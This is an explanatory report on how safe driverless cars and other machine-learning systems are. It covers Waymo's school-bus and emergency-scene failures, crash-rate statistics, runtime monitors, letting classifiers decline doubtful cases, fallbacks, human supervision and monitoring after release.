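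Driverless cars seem to fail at both perception and judgement in emergency scenes. On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to driverless car developers about what NHTSA calls a "clear pattern" of interference with police and rescue crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and demanded solutions by the end of the month, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

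The letter doesn't name a company, but Axios (2026) reported that it was clearly aimed at Waymo. A Waymo car picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin had blocked an ambulance heading to the scene. Waymo declined to comment. Human drivers who obstruct an ambulance can be fined or jailed, but the penalty for a company is unclear.

### How the crash rate can be low when the lapses are so basic

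People crash mostly because they are inattentive, tired, drunk or in a hurry, and a machine is none of these. The gains are largest in the types of crash where these failings matter most. Over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and in the IIHS sample most of these happened because another driver ran into the Waymo car.

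Responding correctly to a stopped school bus depends less on quick reactions than on understanding why everyone else is waiting, which a tired driver can usually do as well as a rested one. So there is no reason to expect a car that reacts quickly at intersections to be equally good at interpreting a bus, a row of cones or a police officer's gesture.

The two kinds of evidence also hardly overlap. None of the school bus incidents in the recall led to a collision, so they didn't affect the crash rate. If a patient dies because a robotaxi delayed the ambulance, the crash rate doesn't change either.

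Waymo noted in the school bus recall that its sensors could still detect and avoid pedestrians while a car was passing a bus. This probably makes such a passing less dangerous than one by a driver looking at her phone. But by the reasoning behind the rule of three, 19 passings without a collision show only that fewer than about 15% of passings would end in one. And if a child runs out from behind the bus, any car may have too little distance to stop.

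On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child within two blocks of a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA has opened an investigation, noting that it was drop-off time and that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The crash is presumably one of the seven in Waymo's statistics that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. Those statistics don't show whether the car should have been going more slowly past a school at that hour, which is what a court would ask about a human driver.

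This case shows the conflict between Koopman and the RAND study in practice, because the fleet is safer overall but has a known fault. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known school bus case and the end of the repair. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 50 more injury crashes over those miles, three of them serious. Taking every car off the road would therefore probably have done more harm than good.

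But the Austin school district asked only that the cars be kept away from schools for a few hours a day. That would have removed much of the danger from the fault while losing little of the benefit. The low crash rate is a good reason to keep the fleet running, but it does little to justify letting the cars drive past schools before the fault is fixed.

The fault spread to thousands of cars because they shared software, but this also let Waymo correct all of them within two weeks, which no one could do with thousands of human drivers. Someone has to notice the fault first, though. Waymo found this one by looking for buses that its cars had passed rather than by counting crashes, and the cameras on Austin's buses provided a check that Waymo did not control.

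### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

None of this applies to other companies. The United States requires them to report crashes but not mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that most don't disclose it. Without it, nobody can calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to report mileage by month and place, and whether a person was supervising.

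Tesla's cars had driven only about 380,000 miles without a human supervisor by July 2026, according to Electrek. At the human crash rates Waymo uses as its baseline, human drivers would have had one or two injury crashes over that distance and probably no serious ones. Even if Tesla's cars had no injury crashes, that record would be compatible with an injury crash rate twice that of human drivers.

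Zoox, which Amazon owns, reported 53 crashes between 2021 and 2024, ten of which a person might have reported to the police. It has published too little mileage data to calculate a crash rate. It began offering rides to the public only in 2025, so these earlier crashes are a poor guide to its present service.

The American data do not cover the driverless taxis that Chinese companies run in China. To interpret a crash count from one of those companies, as with Waymo's, a reader would need to know the distance driven without a human driver, what counted as a crash, and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets.

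In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

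## Can operating limits, fallbacks and human supervision make up for an unreliable machine?

An imperfect machine may be good enough if it works only where it does well, passes doubtful cases to someone else, stops safely when it is in trouble, or has a supervisor who catches its mistakes. The Austin school district asked Waymo for the first of these, an operating limit that would have kept Waymo's cars away from schools for a few hours a day. These measures still require something or someone to notice that the machine is in difficulty.

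### Detecting the limits of operation

A maker whose cameras can't cope with heavy snow can exclude it from the operating conditions, but heavy snow may start to fall when the vehicle is already on the road. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a proposal for maintaining the safety cases of automated vehicles, accepts that vehicles in an open environment will inevitably leave their operating conditions at times. In its example, the safety case for an automated truck that drives between depots has to show that the truck measures snowfall correctly, recognises when the snow exceeds its limit, and stops in response.

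If the truck misclassifies heavy snow as light snow, it won't begin to stop, because its software has detected no problem. Judging snowfall from camera images is a perception task, and the snow that hides pedestrians may also make the snowfall estimate wrong. Other limits are easier to check, because a satellite receiver can show whether the truck is on an approved road and a thermometer can show whether it is freezing.

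*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor on software that finds the runway in pictures taken during a landing. The first compares the aircraft's position and angle with the declared limits. The second measures simple properties of the picture, such as brightness, and rejects pictures with unusual values. The third rejects a detection if the model's internal activity differs from what normally accompanies a correct detection. The table gives the results per 1,000 simulated pictures, and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

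| Monitor | Wrong answers let through | Right answers rejected | Pictures accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 0 | 1,000 | 20.2% |
| Declared limits | 156 | 159 | 795 | 19.6% |
| Picture properties | 161 | 150 | 809 | 19.9% |
| Activity inside the model | 162 | 66 | 894 | 18.1% |
| All three | 105 | 311 | 592 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all the pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many good pictures are not ready for safety-critical use.

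They also damaged the pictures. When they added a medium blur like that of frosted glass, the model was wrong on 39% of the pictures. The second and third monitors together accepted two-thirds of the blurred pictures, and the model was wrong on 41% of those, so its accepted answers were slightly less reliable than its answers overall. When the pictures were instead moderately out of focus, the monitors rejected every one, including the 58% that the model had got right.

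These monitors were deliberately simple, and a better one might do much more. A harder problem is that software doesn't always detect that an input is unfamiliar. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026), a study of skin photographs, describes valid pictures taken in an unfamiliar way that novelty detectors accept as ordinary but the diagnostic model gets wrong. Detectors can also flag new situations that the system handles well. Flehmig and colleagues therefore propose adding a view of the system's inner workings to the novelty alarm, so that a person can decide whether to trigger a fallback. That person needs time to make this difficult judgement.

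### Declining doubtful cases

A machine can also decline individual cases within its operating conditions. An airline's refund agent might pass a claim to a clerk whenever its confidence is low. Two numbers describe the result:

Coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

Error rate on answered cases = wrong answers given ÷ cases answered

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a classifier of small everyday pictures, which got 7.08% of 10,000 test pictures wrong. When the classifier declined the pictures it was least certain about, it still classified 84.8% of pictures and got 2.05% of those wrong.

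| | Pictures | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% |
| Answered | 8,482 | 174 | 2.05% |
| Declined | 1,518 | 534 | 35% |

A person still has to classify the 1,518 declined pictures. If she gets 5% of them wrong, she adds 76 errors, and the total error rate is 2.5%. If these pictures are hard for people too and she gets 20% wrong, the total is 4.8%, which is not much better than the classifier's original 7.1%.

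How often a machine should decline depends on what its errors cost. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the best rule to work by Chow in 1970. If the person who takes over is always right, the rule is to decline whenever:

Chance of error > cost of declining ÷ cost of an error

For example, if a clerk's check costs £4 and a wrong refund costs £80, the agent should pass to the clerk any claim on which its chance of error exceeds 5%. This works only if the agent is well calibrated.

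Gogulapati chose the confidence limit using 1,000 separate labelled pictures, and set it strictly enough to be 95% confident that the true error rate on answered pictures was below 5%. With only 250 pictures, two of the five ways of scoring doubt could not meet that standard at any limit. The guarantee assumes that future pictures come from the same source as the labelled ones. The experiment tested only one model, and it used clean pictures, so it doesn't show what happens in bad conditions.

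Letting a machine decline to answer fails as a safeguard when the machine is confident about its wrong answers. For example, a camera system that always declines the 100 pictures in every 1,000 about which it is least confident will still give any wrong answers that fall among the other 900.

| Per 1,000 pictures | Clear weather | Frost |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before declining | 50 | 300 |
| Errors among the 100 declined | 40 | 30 |
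| Errors among the 900 answered | 10 | 270 |
| Error rate on answered pictures | 1.1% | 30% |

In frost, the declined pictures contain no more errors than a random hundred would. Coverage is 90% in both columns, so an engineer watching only coverage would not notice any change.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this pattern in 16 models that classify satellite images. Their average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate artificial cloud and 15% under heavy cloud. As the images got worse, the benefit of letting the models decline the 10% of images they were least confident about shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models, declining made the remaining answers less accurate. Using clear images to correct the models' confidence hardly helped, because those images contain no information about cloud.

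*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also reports growing overconfidence under distribution shift, in tests that included cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital system. It sensibly recommends combining the option to decline with a detector for such shifts, but the runway experiment shows that these detectors can miss the changes that matter. Declining therefore works well for difficult cases of a familiar kind but poorly in unfamiliar conditions.

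### Stopping, handing over and calling for help

A *fallback* is what a system does when it cannot continue safely. In driving, the fallback is meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, which *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes as a lower-risk state reached through a special manoeuvre. The usual example is parking at the roadside.

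A car can stop without human help, but stopping in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than continuing slowly. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites evidence that when and how a car stops after a fault affects safety. It also describes monitors that detect when the car is approaching an operating limit and restrict its behaviour early, so that it might slow down as fog thickens and take the next exit.

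Stopping is also more disruptive when many cars do it together. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, reports that at least 100 robotaxis halted in the middle of the road in Wuhan. Office agents can also stop at a bad moment. For example, an agent that halts while changing a booking may already have cancelled the old flight without buying the new one.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the people who oversee industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) bases the choice of fallback mainly on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. An aircraft in the air can't shut down, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it. If a failure develops over several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it develops in seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable.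 Where no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the plant.

At 70 miles an hour on a motorway, a car travels about 31 metres a second. If a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer, the car covers about 310 metres first. She also has to know what is around her, so grabbing the wheel quickly would not prove that she was ready. Bainbridge notes that plant operators would arrive up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Handing over to a driver therefore suits events the car can foresee, such as the end of an approved road, much better than sudden ones, such as an overturned lorry around a bend.

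Remote staff can help a car that has already stopped, since nobody has to react within seconds. But they see the street through the car's cameras, and they can make mistakes, as the assistant who misjudged the school bus in Austin did. They can also be overwhelmed. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute. About eight assistants would be busy on average, so a team of 12 would normally be enough. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights and all the cars asked at once, the same team would need about 83 minutes to answer them.

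Remote help is of no use when the car doesn't recognise that it needs help. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while debris was cleared. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo car edged towards a gap between the patrol cars, and the officers had to block it with their vehicles. The patrol had no contact with Waymo about the incident, before or afterwards. Officers can shout at a human driver, but the people who might have corrected this car were not at the scene.

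### Why better machines get worse supervisors

Designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much of her job as they can. Bainbridge points out that this leaves her with two jobs, doing the tasks nobody knew how to automate and watching the machine so she can take over when it fails, and that automation makes her worse at both.

People need practice to take over from a machine. Experienced plant operators correct a process with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct again. An expert who has only watched for years may be inexperienced again. She also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned to do the work by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

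Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

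If a supervisor corrects every error she notices and does no harm otherwise, the result is a simple product:

Final error rate = machine's error rate × share of its errors that the supervisor misses

The numbers in this table are hypothetical.

| Per 10,000 cases | Machine's errors | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, alert supervisor | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Better machine, equally alert supervisor | 20 | 20% | 4 |
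| Better machine, less alert supervisor | 20 | 60% | 12 |

The new machine makes a fifth as many errors as the old one, but the number that supervisors miss falls only from 20 to 12. If the machine had only halved its errors to 50, and supervisors had become just as inattentive, they would have missed 30, more than before. A company that tested the new machine with alert supervisors would have predicted a much better result than it got a year later.

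Supervisors also overrule correct decisions. If the supervisor in the bottom row changes one in 500 of the machine's 9,980 correct answers, she adds 20 errors. The total is then 32, compared with 20 for the machine alone, so the company would do better without supervision.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. A hospital could similarly have radiologists read some scans without software. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as specific responses. Planting machine errors to keep operators alert could make them stop trusting the system. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, since its operators get the least practice at work.

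### Do people and AI do better together?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The opposite mistake is to ignore good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that can be read as showing the harm done by both mistakes. People judged hotel reviews and photographs of birds, with and without advice from an AI system that was right 73% of the time on each task.

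| Correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The advice helped in both tasks, but on hotel reviews people would have scored higher by accepting every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This is a problem for supervision, because companies tend to automate tasks that the machine does better than the person who will check it.

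The study combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new.

| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 study | 2026 study |
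|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

In the 2024 study, teams beat both members by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. The overall loss is less certain than these figures suggest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 study found no overall effect in either direction among experiments from 2022 and 2023. In the 2026 study, only 171 of 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

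Neither study shows whether a dangerous machine needs a supervisor. Average accuracy counts all errors equally, but a supervisor who slightly lowers an agent's accuracy may still be worth employing if she stops it from deleting a database. However, these experiments may make real supervision look better than it is, because people working with an AI that gets 27% of hotel reviews wrong are reminded to be careful far more often than someone supervising a machine that fails once a month.

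Both studies give some support to dividing the work instead of having a person check everything. Only three experiments in the 2024 study assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their positive result could have been due to chance. The 2026 study found better team performance where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a form of this approach by assigning a second radiologist only to the scans with the highest risk score.

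### Monitoring after release

The UN rules on driverless vehicles require makers to monitor their cars in service. Flehmig and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems but doesn't prescribe a method. The main obstacle is that in daily use there are no correct answers to check the machine's output against. Unlike test images, the images a truck's camera records on the road have no labels.

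*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests tracking *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold. Two such indicators for the truck are the share of heavy snowfalls it fails to detect and the share of emergency manoeuvres that end in a safe stop. The maker can count the stops from the truck's own records, but it needs an independent source, such as weather stations along the route, to count the snowfalls the truck misses.

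When an indicator crosses its limit, engineers look for the cause. They may find that the limit rested on a wrong assumption and adjust it, or that the truck misses too much snow, in which case they might add a sensor or narrow the operating conditions. Changing the limit is much cheaper than changing the truck, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to review the choice between them.

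For office and medical systems, the simplest check is to have people review a random sample of finished cases. Suppose an airline's agent normally gets 2% of claims wrong and the rate doubles to 4%. To detect such a change, the airline reviews a sample each month and investigates if it finds more errors than chance would easily explain at the usual 2% rate.

| Claims reviewed each month | Errors expected at 2% | Errors expected at 4% | Investigate at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the doubling |
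|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 8 | 9 errors | about 2% | about 40% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 30 errors | about 2% | about 95% |

The sample has to include claims that the agent settled by itself, because its confident mistakes are among them. Clerks already see the claims it declined to decide. Customers may complain if they were wrongly refused, but probably won't if they were overpaid.

An update can invalidate earlier checks. Gogulapati's guarantee applies only to a fixed model, so each new version needs its confidence limit tested again. The labelled pictures can be reused for this as long as they still resemble what the system receives. A company can also replay recorded cases and release the new version to a small part of its fleet first. A small release limits the harm from a bad update but may not reveal the fault. If only a twentieth of Waymo's cars had received the release that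 made them pass school buses, the Austin school district would probably have counted about one case instead of 19, and a company might easily dismiss a single case as an isolated mistake.

Monitoring can also lead a regulator to narrow the conditions in which a machine may operate. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after incidents involving closed lanes, construction zones and the police roadblock. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and issued a recall, with new software as the remedy, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Waymo's June update was already meant to keep the cars out of freeway construction zones. A freeway ban also removes the trips the cars handled well, but it is easier for a car to obey than a ban on construction zones, because the car can find freeways on a map and doesn't have to recognise a construction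 zone first.
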